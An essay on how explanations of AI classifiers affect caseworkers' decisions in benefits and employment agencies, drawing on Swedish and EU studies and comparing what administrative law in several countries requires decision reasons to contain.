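None of these methods can yet prove on its own why the warehouse worker's claim was refused. Checking whether a network's reasoning was sound is even further off, and Caputo treats it as a speculative possibility for administrative law. For now, an auditor who finds a suspicious circuit or an implausible reason should test it by replaying the case with an altered letter, which does not require trusting the explanation.

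## What caseworkers can use, and what explanations do to their decisions

Caseworker 17 confirmed the warehouse worker's refusal in six seconds and did not open her letter. An explanation on his screen might have prompted him to open it or made him more comfortable leaving it closed. Faithfulness tests such as comprehensiveness can't show which, because no caseworker takes part in them.

### A test for a usable explanation

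An explanation is usable if it is true and helps a caseworker, in the time available, catch the classifier's wrong outputs and accept the correct ones. An explanation can meet some of these conditions but not others.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 810 |
| With explanation | 80 of 200 | 100 of 800 | 780 |

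In this invented example, the explanation helps caseworkers catch 30 more errors, but they also overturn 60 more correct outputs. The agency would have made 800 correct decisions with no review at all. If $q$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that caseworkers catch, and $f$ the share of right outputs that they overturn, the share of correct decisions is

$$A=(1-q)(1-f)+q\,c$$

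An explanation therefore improves decisions only if $q\,\Delta c>(1-q)\,\Delta f$, where $\Delta$ is the change the explanation causes. If 20% of outputs are wrong, $c$ has to rise more than four times as much as $f$, and if 5% are wrong, more than 19 times as much. An accurate classifier therefore leaves little room for explanations to help. An agency that considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong award can weight the two errors differently.

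Whether an explanation is true needs its own test, because a false explanation can still improve a decision. Random highlights might get caseworker 17 to open the letter and notice the back operation. He would then decide better, but if the claimant asked about the score, he would give a false account of it.

### Ten factors on a Swedish caseworker's screen

The Swedish Public Employment Service gave explanations to both caseworkers and the public. In 2020 it launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which independent providers train or guide jobseekers, and a tool recommends who should get a place. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) describes the first version of the tool's model as a neural network but does not call it a transformer. Its input was data fields rather than letters.

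The tool worked as follows:

1. The network read 26 variables about the jobseeker, such as age, gender, education and earlier unemployment, along with data about her postal area, including its unemployment and income levels.
2. It estimated probabilities for 14 future employment statuses. It had learned these from 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each describing one jobseeker at one moment.
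3. The software added two of these probabilities to get a "job chance", the probability of having permanent, temporary or part-time work within six months.
4. It combined the job chance with the number of days she had been unemployed, using thresholds set by officials. The outcome was "too near the job market", "suitable for Prepare and Match" or "too far away from the job market".
5. The caseworker's screen showed the outcome and a ranked list of ten factors.

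Officials adjusted the thresholds to fit resources and participation targets, so a jobseeker could lose a place even if her circumstances had not changed. The software also randomly reversed some outcomes close to a threshold so that the agency could study the programme's effects. A list of personal factors could not have correctly explained those reversed outcomes.

The screen did not show the job chance. A long-term unemployed person with a 5% chance and another with a 45% chance would both have appeared as "too far away", although the second was very close to getting a place. The agency's stored records of every assessment did include the job chance, along with the recommended outcome, and IFAU's *Krom* (2021), an evaluation by a Swedish government institute, used them.

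Caseworkers also did not see how often the tool was right. The agency measured how often it correctly predicted whether someone would find work within six months. It was right 68% of the time overall, but 56% for young people and 81% for people with disabilities. Random assignment would have scored 57%. Classifying everyone as needing support would have scored 82%, because most registered jobseekers do not find work within six months. That would not have helped the agency ration places, however. A caseworker who knew the figure for young people would have had good reason to check their cases more carefully.

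### What the caseworkers could not work out

IFAU interviewed 14 caseworkers in autumn 2020, each from a different office. When the tool produced an outcome, their job was to check that the tool had used the right data, consider whether there were special reasons to depart from the outcome, and tell the jobseeker the result.

The list of factors was little help with the second and third tasks. One caseworker said, in Berman and colleagues' translation, "One cannot really figure out why one got that decision." Berman and colleagues also interviewed 15 managers, strategists and caseworkers. One strategist told them that staff could try to explain what information went into the tool but not why it reached a particular result.

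The agency also gave staff a document with examples of how the model worked, such as less education putting someone further from the job market. Berman and colleagues take this as a sign that caseworkers needed more than the ranking. That is plausible, but the document may have misled them, because its examples imply that each factor has the same effect on everyone. A neural network can weigh the same level of education differently depending on a person's age or home town.

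Caseworkers would have found it hard to act on even a good explanation. The agency told them to follow the recommendation in most cases, and they had to contact a special working group to overrule a negative one. Some were reluctant to do so because the group rarely allowed exceptions. Correcting data was also laborious. Several caseworkers complained to IFAU about technical problems, such as sometimes having to restart a case to fix a small mistake.

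Berman and colleagues found no measurement of whether caseworkers decided better with the tool than without it. In an indirect test, the agency added caseworkers' ratings of jobseekers' motivation and skills to a simple statistical model, but this did not improve the model's predictions. In *Predicting re-employment* (2023), however, jobseekers' forecasts, and to a lesser extent caseworkers', sometimes contained information that the algorithm had missed. An explanation could help a caseworker recognise such cases by showing what the algorithm had taken into account.

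### Four factors in the jobseeker's letter

Jobseekers received a template letter with slots for the outcome and four factors. In a positive letter, the agency explained that it had compared the person's information with statistics to assess how close she was to the job market. It then listed the main contributing factors "in your case", such as the length of her unemployment, her unemployment history, her city and her working time. The agency told caseworkers not to edit this text, and it sent written reasons for a refusal only on request.

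The template always listed unemployment duration first. The other factors were ranked with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for cases close to the individual one. LIME gives each factor a positive or negative weight, but the letter listed only the factors' names, so a jobseeker could not tell whether her age had raised or lowered her predicted chance of finding a job.

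Berman's *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the letter sentence by sentence. "The assessment" could mean either how near the person was to the job market or whether the programme suited her. "Near" could even refer to geography. Software had written the reasons, but the word "we" and the caseworker's signature suggested that a person had weighed the statistics and written them. The letter did not mention the thresholds.

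Some of the content was also inaccurate. The longer someone had been unemployed, the less each further day affected the outcome, yet duration always came first in the list. The other three factors concerned the job chance, which was only part of the decision. In Berman's example, a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has a job chance of 40%, and the tool classifies him as too near the job market. His age lowered his job chance, but the letter lists it as a factor in the assessment that he is near the job market. A reader would conclude that his age had raised his job chance.

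These findings come from comparing the letter with descriptions of the tool, not from interviews with jobseekers. The agency refused to give Berman and colleagues access to the model, citing the risk of manipulation and cyberattacks, so they could not measure how often LIME ranked the factors wrongly. But the problem with age would remain even if LIME ranked them perfectly, because a ranking of influences on the job chance is misleading as a ranking of influences on the decision.

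A letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency gave the kind of reason that was missing. It told a recipient that her benefit would fall because she had worked 24 hours a week, more than half-time. She could dispute the hours or argue that they did not show that her ability to work had improved. This example does not settle whether a letter that only names factors meets the legal duty to give reasons.

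*Too Far Away from the Job Market* suggests leaving out the factors altogether and telling people about the tool, the agency's admission criteria and the category they were placed in. Berman and colleagues also wrote a sample letter for a linear model:

| Part of the assessment | Points |
|---|---|
| Long and repeated unemployment | +5 |
| Looking for part-time work | +2 |
| Good local job market | −3 |
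| Need for support | 4 |
| Range in which the agency offers a place | 3–7 |

The agency had tested simpler models. A linear regression was right 66% of the time and a decision tree combined with six regressions 74%, compared with 68% for the neural network. The comparison is only approximate because the simpler models predicted how long unemployment would last instead of the probability of finding work within six months. Still, the agency does not seem to have gained much accuracy by choosing a model that its staff could not explain.

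The agency replaced the model in April 2023. According to its report to the government (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023), the new model includes how long a person has been registered and performs better than the old one. Caseworkers must now treat the model's result, whether positive or negative, as one part of an overall assessment. The Swedish Public Employment Service's undated *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* describes the result as a recommendation and lists 16 types of data behind it. These changes give caseworkers more reason to form their own view, but a list of data types doesn't show them how the data affected a particular result.

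A simple model may not be enough either. Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with five variables, small enough for a caseworker to show a jobseeker in full. A jobseeker who doubts that she will find work gets an 83% risk of future unemployment whatever her other answers. In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) observed Danish caseworkers struggling to understand a prediction of long-term unemployment. Neither the caseworkers nor the jobseekers saw clearly what it was for. If this was the same tool, being able to follow the calculation did not tell staff what to do with the result.

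### A field experiment with 156 counsellors

Around the time of the Swedish launch, Wan, Belo and colleagues tested explanations on counsellors at a public employment service elsewhere in the EU (*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, 2024). They gave the counsellors a model that predicted who would be unemployed for at least a year. The model used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, rather than a transformer.

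The experiment ran at six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. All the counsellors saw a probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. At three randomly chosen centres, 79 counsellors also saw six factors selected by SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs; the 77 at the other three did not. For a high rating, the screen showed only factors that had raised the predicted risk. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and they scored their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers checked who had stayed unemployed.

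Wan and colleagues expected explanations to cause problems when they contradicted what counsellors already believed. To find a factor on which the model and counsellors disagreed, they used data from the centres without explanations. One regression showed which features went with a high-risk prediction, and another showed which features led counsellors to change the rating. The results conflicted on college education, which the model associated with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower the risk ratings of people with a degree.

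The published analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. The researchers worked out which factors SHAP would have shown at the centres without explanations, so they could compare similar cases. The table adds up their regression coefficients to give the effect of showing the factors.

| Effect of showing the SHAP factors | College not among them | College among them |
|---|---|---|
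| Accuracy, all cases | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Accuracy when the counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Accuracy when the counsellor changed it | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Confidence when the counsellor kept it (1–5) | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Confidence when the counsellor changed it (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Explanations made counsellors' decisions worse overall, and much worse when the explanations included college education. The extra loss in those cases was 10.4 points (standard error 3.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the harm came from cases in which counsellors overruled the model.

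Wan and colleagues think that seeing "college education" drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant factors. The display may also have contributed, since it showed counsellors six reasons for a high rating and none against it. The experiment did not record how counsellors reached their decisions, so it can't separate these explanations.

Each group had only three centres, so differences between the centres could account for the general loss of 3.5 points. They are less likely to explain the larger loss for graduates, because a centre with weaker counsellors should do worse on its other cases too. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed who found work. Wan and colleagues accept that counsellors' beliefs could be more accurate than the model in other circumstances.

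### Over-reliance and selective use

Rejecting good advice was a bigger problem in this experiment than over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs that a proper check would have caught. When counsellors saw no explanations, and excluding cases where college mattered, their final ratings were 43 percentage points less likely to be right if they had changed a high-risk rating than if they had kept it.

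Counsellors did better with graduates. For this group, the gap between changed and kept ratings was only 16 points without explanations, but 28 points with them. Counsellors seem to have known something useful about which graduates would find work, and the explanations made them worse at using it.

The confidence results do suggest over-reliance. When counsellors saw college education among the factors and kept the rating, they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Staff confidence would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the explanations worked.

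Results from people outside public administration also need careful interpretation. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* cites an experiment in which students trusted an automated grading system more when it explained their grade, but more trust is an improvement only if the grade is correct. The email experiment by Bogani and colleagues measured accuracy, but its participants were members of the public who had no caseload and did not answer to an appeals body.

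Caseworkers can also follow advice only when it suits them. Flügge and colleagues held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from different Danish public services, then interviewed five who worked in job placement. The caseworkers valued AI when it could help them justify a request for extra resources to managers, or a programme assignment to a jobseeker. An official who wants a particular outcome could therefore cite the tool only when its recommendation supports that outcome. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but an agency could check by comparing how often each caseworker overrules recommendations in each direction.

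In Sweden, the rules encouraged over-reliance. A caseworker who spotted a wrong refusal had to persuade a working group that rarely agreed, while accepting the refusal took no extra effort. If an agency wants explanations to help caseworkers correct errors, it has to make disagreeing with a refusal about as easy as accepting it.

### Matching the method to the user

A caseworker may have a few minutes for each claim. An appeal officer has the file and a specific complaint, an auditor can study thousands of cases, and a claimant knows her own circumstances but usually sees only her own decision. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each method works, not a measured result.

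| User | Method | What the user can read off | Likely misreading | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Highlighted words | Which passages to reread first | "The other words did not matter" | Short, with examples such as "no evidence" |
| Caseworker | Ranked list of factors | Which data to check | "Every factor pushed towards this outcome" | Short, if the list gives values and directions |
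| Caseworker | Named facts and a written rule | Whether each answer matches the letter | "These facts are all that matters in the file" | Knowledge of the regulation |
| Appeal officer | Log entry with the extracted text | Whether the agency scored the right text with the approved version | "The log is in order, so the decision is right" | A guide to the fields |
| Appeal officer | Score after a stated change to the letter | Whether the outcome depended on something the law disregards | "A higher score proves entitlement" | Practice in choosing changes |
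| Appeal officer | Justification written by a language model | Points to check in the file | "These are the classifier's own reasons" | Practice in finding unsupported statements |
| Auditor | Replay of many altered letters | Which cues change the score, and how often | "Cues we did not test have no effect" | Statistics and access to the model |
| Auditor | Circuits and sparse autoencoders | Parts of the network to investigate | "Another competent analyst would find the same" | Specialist |
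| Affected person | The data the model received | A misread word or a missing page | "The data are right, so the decision is right" | None |
| Affected person | Counterfactual | One change that would have altered the outcome | "Nothing else counted against me" | None to read it; advice on contesting |
| Affected person | Points for each data field | What each field added or took away | "This caused my situation" | A short note on the points |

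A caseworker in a hurry can best start with the extracted text shown beside the original letter, then move on to named facts that he can confirm or correct. He can check both without knowing how the network works. Highlights are harder to use because he must remember that text without a highlight may still have affected the classification.

If a caseworker thinks that a sentence about part-time work in a letter influenced the score, the software could let him remove the sentence and run the model again. Berman and colleagues suggest giving staff and jobseekers this kind of "what if" tool, which they consider technically trivial. For letters, building the tool is easier than teaching people to make sensible changes and to treat a changed score as a reason to look at the case again.

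### Explanation cards

Many of these misreadings are predictable, so the provider can warn users in advance. The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues do this by stating what a reader may and may not conclude from an explanation. The provider does the extra analysis because it has access to the model and the user usually doesn't.

Their card for SHAP is written for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. The patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor might wrongly assume that similar patients have similar values. If a plot shows the values rising with age, the doctor might also wrongly conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, or that risk rises with age in general. In one case, the SHAP values appeared to rise with age, but the prediction for the patient fell when the researchers raised his age and kept everything else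 the same.

The cause is that changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of his other features. To find out whether this matters, the provider:

1. finds the 50 patients most similar to this one;
2. plots their SHAP values for age;
3. changes each patient's age, keeps the other data fixed, and records how the prediction changes;
4. draws lines on the plot at the largest and smallest changes.

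If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show this effect.

Günther and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Let $\Phi_j$ be the SHAP value of feature $j$ and $U$ the group of similar cases. Suppose that for every feature

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim U}\Bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{X\sim U}\bigl(\Phi_j(X)\mid X^{(j)}\bigr)\Bigr]\leq\varepsilon$$

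so that each SHAP value varies little among people with the same value of that feature. A simple sum of one curve per feature then matches the model within the group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1. On a score from 0 to 1, that could still carry a claim across the threshold, so the card should report the size of the error and not just that the test was passed.

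A card could also work for the warehouse worker's letter if it reported a measured change instead of a range of values. In this invented version, the agency has also removed similar sentences from 50 other letters.

| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Without the sentence about part-time work, the score is 0.53 instead of 0.38. A neutral sentence in its place gives the same result. |
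| Where it holds | This letter and model version 3.2. In 50 other letters, removing a similar sentence raised the score in 41 and lowered it in 9. |
| You may conclude | The sentence lowered the score enough to change the recommendation. |
| You may not conclude | That the claimant is entitled to the benefit, that the rest of the letter did not matter, or that part-time work always lowers the score. |
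| What to do | Read the sentence and check whether the regulation disregards this work. |

The last row goes beyond what the model computes and is probably the most useful one for a caseworker. Templates can fill in the numbers automatically, but someone who knows the regulation has to write the instruction. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings. A busy caseworker could also confirm a long card without reading it, so the agency should test the card under normal time pressure.

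### Staff training after the 2026 change to EU law

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers and deployers to take measures on AI literacy for their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that these people were sufficiently AI-literate, but the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, weakened this duty. Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and they appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

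According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and member states will issue guidance with practical examples. Under the new wording, an agency could arguably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if a caseworker finished it without understanding what a value such as 0.38 means.

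Several Swedish caseworkers told IFAU that they had wanted to practise on fictitious cases before using the new case system, which included the assessment tool. One caseworker who had to train colleagues had little more than a slide presentation to work from. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, counsellors never learned whether their earlier judgements had been right. The researchers recommend giving counsellors this feedback and telling them why the model might associate a degree with long-term unemployment.

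Practice cases can serve as both training and a test of the explanation. The agency would prepare claims to which experts have already agreed the right answers, include some with wrong outputs, and show explanations for a random half. To detect a change from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$ with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

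decisions in each half. In the example of 1,000 claims, the share of wrong outputs caught rose from 25% to 40%. Detecting that rise takes about 150 decisions on wrong outputs in each half. Detecting the rise in overturned right outputs, from 5% to 12.5%, takes about 220 on right ones. With 20 caseworkers, that is about 37 practice claims each. The agency should plan for somewhat more, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other, and it should set the same time limit that caseworkers have on an ordinary day.

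## What administrative law requires reasons to contain

Even a caseworker who understands the score of 0.38 can't give it as the reason for refusing the warehouse worker's claim. The agency has to state which legal condition the worker does not meet and which facts show this.

### What reasons are for

A claimant needs to know the reasons for a refusal to decide whether to accept it, send more evidence or appeal. In *Elf Aquitaine* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a fine on an oil company because the European Commission had answered the company's arguments with little more than assertions. According to Fink's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021), the Court requires reasons to give a person enough information to know whether the decision may contain an error and to challenge it, and to be clear enough for the Court to review the decision.

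A court needs reasons because it often does not decide the case afresh. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that a court in judicial review typically asks whether the authority followed a fair procedure, stayed within its powers and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable authority. If the agency gave only the score, the court could not tell whether the agency had counted work that the regulation disregards.

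Writing reasons can also change the decision, because an official who has to look for a ground for refusal may find that there isn't one. If caseworker 17 had been required to name the condition that the warehouse worker failed to meet, he would have had to open her letter and look for it.

### Two refusals of the same claim

Suppose that regulation 12, invented for this example, grants incapacity benefit to people who can't stand for more than twenty minutes and who prove this with a medical certificate. Regulation 15 tells the agency to disregard work that a claimant gave up within four weeks for health reasons. The agency could refuse the claim with a letter about the score:

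> We have refused your claim. Our software compared your letter with earlier claims and gave it a score of 0.38. A claim needs 0.50 to be accepted. The words "part-time work" lowered your score the most.

It could also send a letter about the law:

> We have refused your claim. Regulation 12 requires a medical certificate showing how long you can stand. You wrote that you cannot stand for more than ten minutes, but we have not received a certificate. Under regulation 15, we did not count your part-time work against you. You can send us a certificate or appeal within one month.

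The score letter names no legal condition and does not tell the claimant what evidence is missing, even if every sentence in it is true and its account of the model passes the faithfulness tests. She would probably conclude that her part-time work disqualified her, although regulation 15 provides the opposite. A lawyer could still use the letter, because it suggests that the agency counted something it should have ignored.

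The legal letter tells her what to do next, and a tribunal can check each statement against the file. The letter omits that software recommended the refusal, and that without the sentence about part-time work the score would have been 0.53. If caseworker 17 only confirmed the recommendation, the statement that the agency did not count her work is false. The letter gives adequate reasons only if an official checked the file and reached these conclusions. In that case, the agency could add a line about the software and keep the details of the score in the file.

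### One licence refusal under several laws

Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, and scholars of nine other legal systems each respond to the same hypothetical case. Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps in a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest" without further reasons. The table covers five systems.

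| System | What the authority must state | Must it explain the model? | What can follow if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | The facts and law behind the decision, clearly enough to challenge it | Unsettled | The Court annuls the decision |
| Germany | The main factual and legal grounds, and how it used any discretion | Unsettled; perhaps, if the model replaced an official's judgement | The authority supplies its true reasons late, or a court orders a new decision |
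| France | The legal and factual grounds, and the fact that it used an algorithm | Yes, on request | A fully automated decision without the notice is void |
| UK | Whatever statute or fairness requires | No general duty | A court can quash the decision but may refuse to |
| US | Enough for the person to contest the loss of a protected interest | Sometimes, if the person can't contest it otherwise | A court can stop the authority using the system |

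### EU institutions

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. It does not apply directly to national authorities, such as a benefits agency, but a similar general principle binds them when they apply EU law.

Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU part of Zußner and Wang, expects the Court to annul the refusal Ms Tramp received for lack of reasons. Reasons do not have to cover every detail of fact and law, but merely referring to a program's unintelligible opinion would not meet even this relaxed standard. Ms Tramp might also get an explanation of the program through the rules on access to documents. However, the Court has not decided whether an AI program counts as a document, and the authority could invoke exceptions, such as the one for commercial interests. Parona thinks the Court would probably annul the refusal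 even if it also ordered the authority to explain the program.

Compensation is harder to obtain than annulment. Fink points out that an EU body is liable only for a sufficiently serious breach, and that the Court has sometimes excused an authority that reasonably relied on another authority's assessment. If the Court treated an AI recommendation the same way, relying on the software could protect the EU body from liability for mistakes.

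### Germany

Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds of a written decision. The act exempts decisions issued with the help of automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances do not call for reasons. That exception would only weakly justify the score letter, because a refusal that depends on one person's medical evidence does call for reasons. Social benefits come under a separate code with a similar exception, but claimants can demand written reasons within a year.

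Section 35a of the act allows fully automated decisions only if a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of appreciation. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, the German contributors to Zußner and Wang, consider Ms Tramp's refusal unlawful under this rule because the program weighed factors that an official should have weighed.

They also ask what would happen if the law did allow a program to exercise discretion. In their view, publishing the source code would probably not be enough, because neither the claimant nor the court could understand it. Listing the legal conditions that Ms Tramp fails would not be enough either if nobody had considered them before refusing the licence. The authority would have to find out which factors determined the program's decision and present them to the court. If the program was too opaque for this, the court would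 order a new decision without the program. German courts have not yet decided such a case.

This standard is hard to meet with a transformer, since no current method reliably identifies the determining factors behind a single score. The standard matters less in the warehouse worker's case, because the agency has no discretion to refuse a claimant who meets the conditions. A court can examine the medical evidence itself and order the agency to pay if she meets them. If she does not, the court can uphold the refusal even though the model relied on something irrelevant.

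### France

A French authority that refuses a benefit to which eligible people have a right must state the considerations of law and fact behind the refusal. If it used an algorithm, the code on relations between the public and the administration adds duties about the algorithm itself. The decision must mention it, and on request the authority must disclose, in an intelligible form:

1. how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision;
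2. which data it used and where they came from;
3. its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as they apply to the person's situation;
4. the operations that it carried out.

An agency that used the linear formula from the earlier example could answer all four points in a few lines. The third point is hard to answer for a transformer, because none of its parameters is the weight given to part-time work. SHAP scores are not a substitute, because they are not parameters of the model.

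In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council accepted fully automated decisions about individuals under several conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. It can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if explaining the algorithm would reveal legally protected secrets, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

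Version 3.2 of the benefits classifier does not revise its own rules, because its weights stay fixed until the agency installs a new version. The prohibition would apply if the software retrained itself every night on the caseworkers' confirmations and put the result into use without a check. Fixing the weights does not make them intelligible, so an agency that uses a transformer with fixed weights may still fail its duty to explain.

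An agency can avoid the Council's conditions by having an official make the final decision. French data protection law already requires this for decisions based on health data, such as those on incapacity benefit. The question is then whether a six-second confirmation counts as making the decision. Either way, the agency must disclose the four points on request, because that duty covers any individual decision based on algorithmic processing.

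### The United Kingdom

UK common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Sales explains that a duty can come from statute, the judicial character of a decision or the requirements of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that a minister who set how long a prisoner had to serve must show "how his mind is working". In a later planning case, it required reasons to be intelligible and to cover the main points in dispute. The score letter would fail this standard because it does not mention the main dispute, which is whether the claimant can stand.

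English law could still bring details of the model before a court. A public authority's duty of candour requires it to give the court a full account of the relevant facts, including unfavourable ones. Sales suggests that for automated systems this duty should apply before the claim begins, because a claimant needs to know how the system works to show that she has an arguable case. He would also consider requiring the authority to explain how the system performs beyond the individual case if there are signs of a systemic fault.

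The software's supplier may object to disclosing commercially sensitive information. Gordon Anthony, the UK contributor to Zußner and Wang, thinks a court could order disclosure but would be very reluctant to do so. The court might hear parts of the case in private, possibly without Ms Tramp, which would raise serious questions about open justice.

### The United States

The US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of property without due process of law. The two best-known cases on opaque scoring deal with the difficulty of contesting a score, which also arises with transformer classifiers, although neither case involved one.

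In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their budgets for publicly funded care. Some budgets had fallen sharply, and the state's notices did not explain why. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the state over these notices. A year later, the trial court found the formula itself too unreliable for due process. The state had discarded most of its historical records when building the formula because of errors and gaps. It later agreed to develop a new method. The case shows that an accurate explanation is not always enough, because the formula it explains may be arbitrary.

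Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and it treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. The company kept its method secret. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a wrong score, since a new calculation could change other teachers' results. It settled the case by agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

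Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, the US contributors to Zußner and Wang, are less hopeful about software from private companies. They expect trade secrets to prevail in most cases, as in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing. Under the Houston ruling, however, a claimant can win even if the software stays secret. The judge reasoned that a court could stop the district from basing dismissals on the company's method, and did not order the company to reveal it.

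Neither case fully covers the warehouse worker, because she is applying for a new benefit, while the people in Idaho already received care and the teachers already had jobs. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have a protected interest in a benefit, although many lower courts have accepted that they can.

Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the records that US courts review. It would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. This would have helped in Idaho, where the main fault was in the formula. Courts could also reuse one dossier across thousands of claims. However, the warehouse worker would not learn from it that her certificate was missing.

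### Is the existing standard for human decisions enough?

Some scholars of administrative law argue that authorities should give the same reasons whether a person or a machine prepared the decision. They distinguish legal explanations from causal ones. Danish law, for example, compensates parents who lose earnings because they care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. To give adequate reasons for a refusal, the authority names the child's illness, states the criteria for a serious illness and explains which of them the child's illness does not meet. Nobody asks the authority to describe the caseworker's brain activity, because neither that nor a description of a network's weights would connect the facts to the law.

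On this view, the claimant loses nothing when the authority starts to use a classifier, because she can demand the same reasons as before and the authority remains responsible for them. Supporters suggest testing drafts with a version of the Turing test, in which a caseworker and a machine each draft a decision on the same case and a senior official signs the more convincing draft without knowing who wrote it. Another proposal is to give some cases only to human drafters, so that the machine keeps learning from new human decisions.

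The comparison with the brain is persuasive for the decision letter but less so for supervision. A caseworker's odd prejudice affects the cases on his desk, while a classifier biased against one clinic's letterhead affects every claimant who uses that clinic. Each refusal could cite a missing certificate and look sound on its own, so the agency would have to test the model itself to find the fault.

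In the blind comparison, the senior official chooses the more convincing draft, but a language model can write convincing reasons for a wrong decision. The official would therefore have to check both drafts against the file before choosing.

### What might need adding

*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a 2022 article on EU law, describes the duty to give reasons as a useful starting point that leaves several aspects unclear when an authority uses AI. It concludes that EU data protection law and the AI Act, then a draft, did not fill these gaps.

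Fink points out that the law does not specify how detailed the reasons must be when an authority has relied on an AI system, or what this requires of the system's design. She wants legislation to answer both questions without waiting for litigation, because people's ability to challenge decisions depends on the answers. She also worries that an authority's justification may amount to "because the machine said so". To counter this, authorities could be required to state how they considered other information and other possible outcomes. In the warehouse worker's case, the official might write that, before refusing the claim, he had considered asking for a certificate.

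One objection to detailed duties is that they can become outdated or turn into standard phrases. The French list includes parameters and weights, which suit a points formula much better than a transformer. A sentence about alternative outcomes could end up in the letter template, and caseworkers would then confirm it as quickly as they confirm the score. The gap has also narrowed since Fink wrote, because the final AI Act includes a right to an explanation of some decisions.

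Even so, courts that decide one case at a time are poorly placed to set standards for testing a system before an agency uses it, and additional duties seem most useful for this kind of testing. A duty to test the classifier on the agency's own claims and keep the results would give courts a record to review without lengthening the refusal letter.

### Justification instead of model explanation

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that people affected by a decision need a justification more than a technical explanation. He writes about credit scoring, but part of the argument concerns legal decisions in general. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the argument that supports it. For a judge, discovery may include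 intuition and mood, but people expect the judge to provide a justification, not an account of discovery. Technical explanation methods describe something like discovery.

Górski also cites studies in which lawyers saw passages that software had highlighted as relevant to its classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument and were unsure what to make of the highlights. Górski describes a justification as a statement of the facts and the relevant legal or contractual provisions, connected by an argument that the person affected and a supervisory body can follow. He therefore reads the right to an explanation broadly enough to include such a justification.

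His best analogy is the expert witness. A Polish court that lacks specialist knowledge asks an expert, and in practice it seldom departs from the expert's opinion. But the opinion does not bind the court, which can't simply state in its judgment that an expert has decided the matter. A benefits agency could treat a classifier in the same way, as a source of advice that an official has to assess and answer for.

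The argument is even stronger for a benefits agency than for a bank. A bank has some freedom to choose its customers, but the agency may refuse a claim only on grounds set out in law, and a technical explanation can't supply those grounds.

A serious objection to judging a decision only by its justification is that an authority can use a biased model and then find a respectable ground for each refusal. Administrative law does not allow this when an authority has discretion. Sales explains that a decision can be unlawful because the authority took an irrelevant consideration into account. He wants courts to ask whether the official considered how the model's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the model is in live use, and which important facts it leaves out. A claimant or court can't answer these questions from the justification alone and also needs evidence about the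 model.

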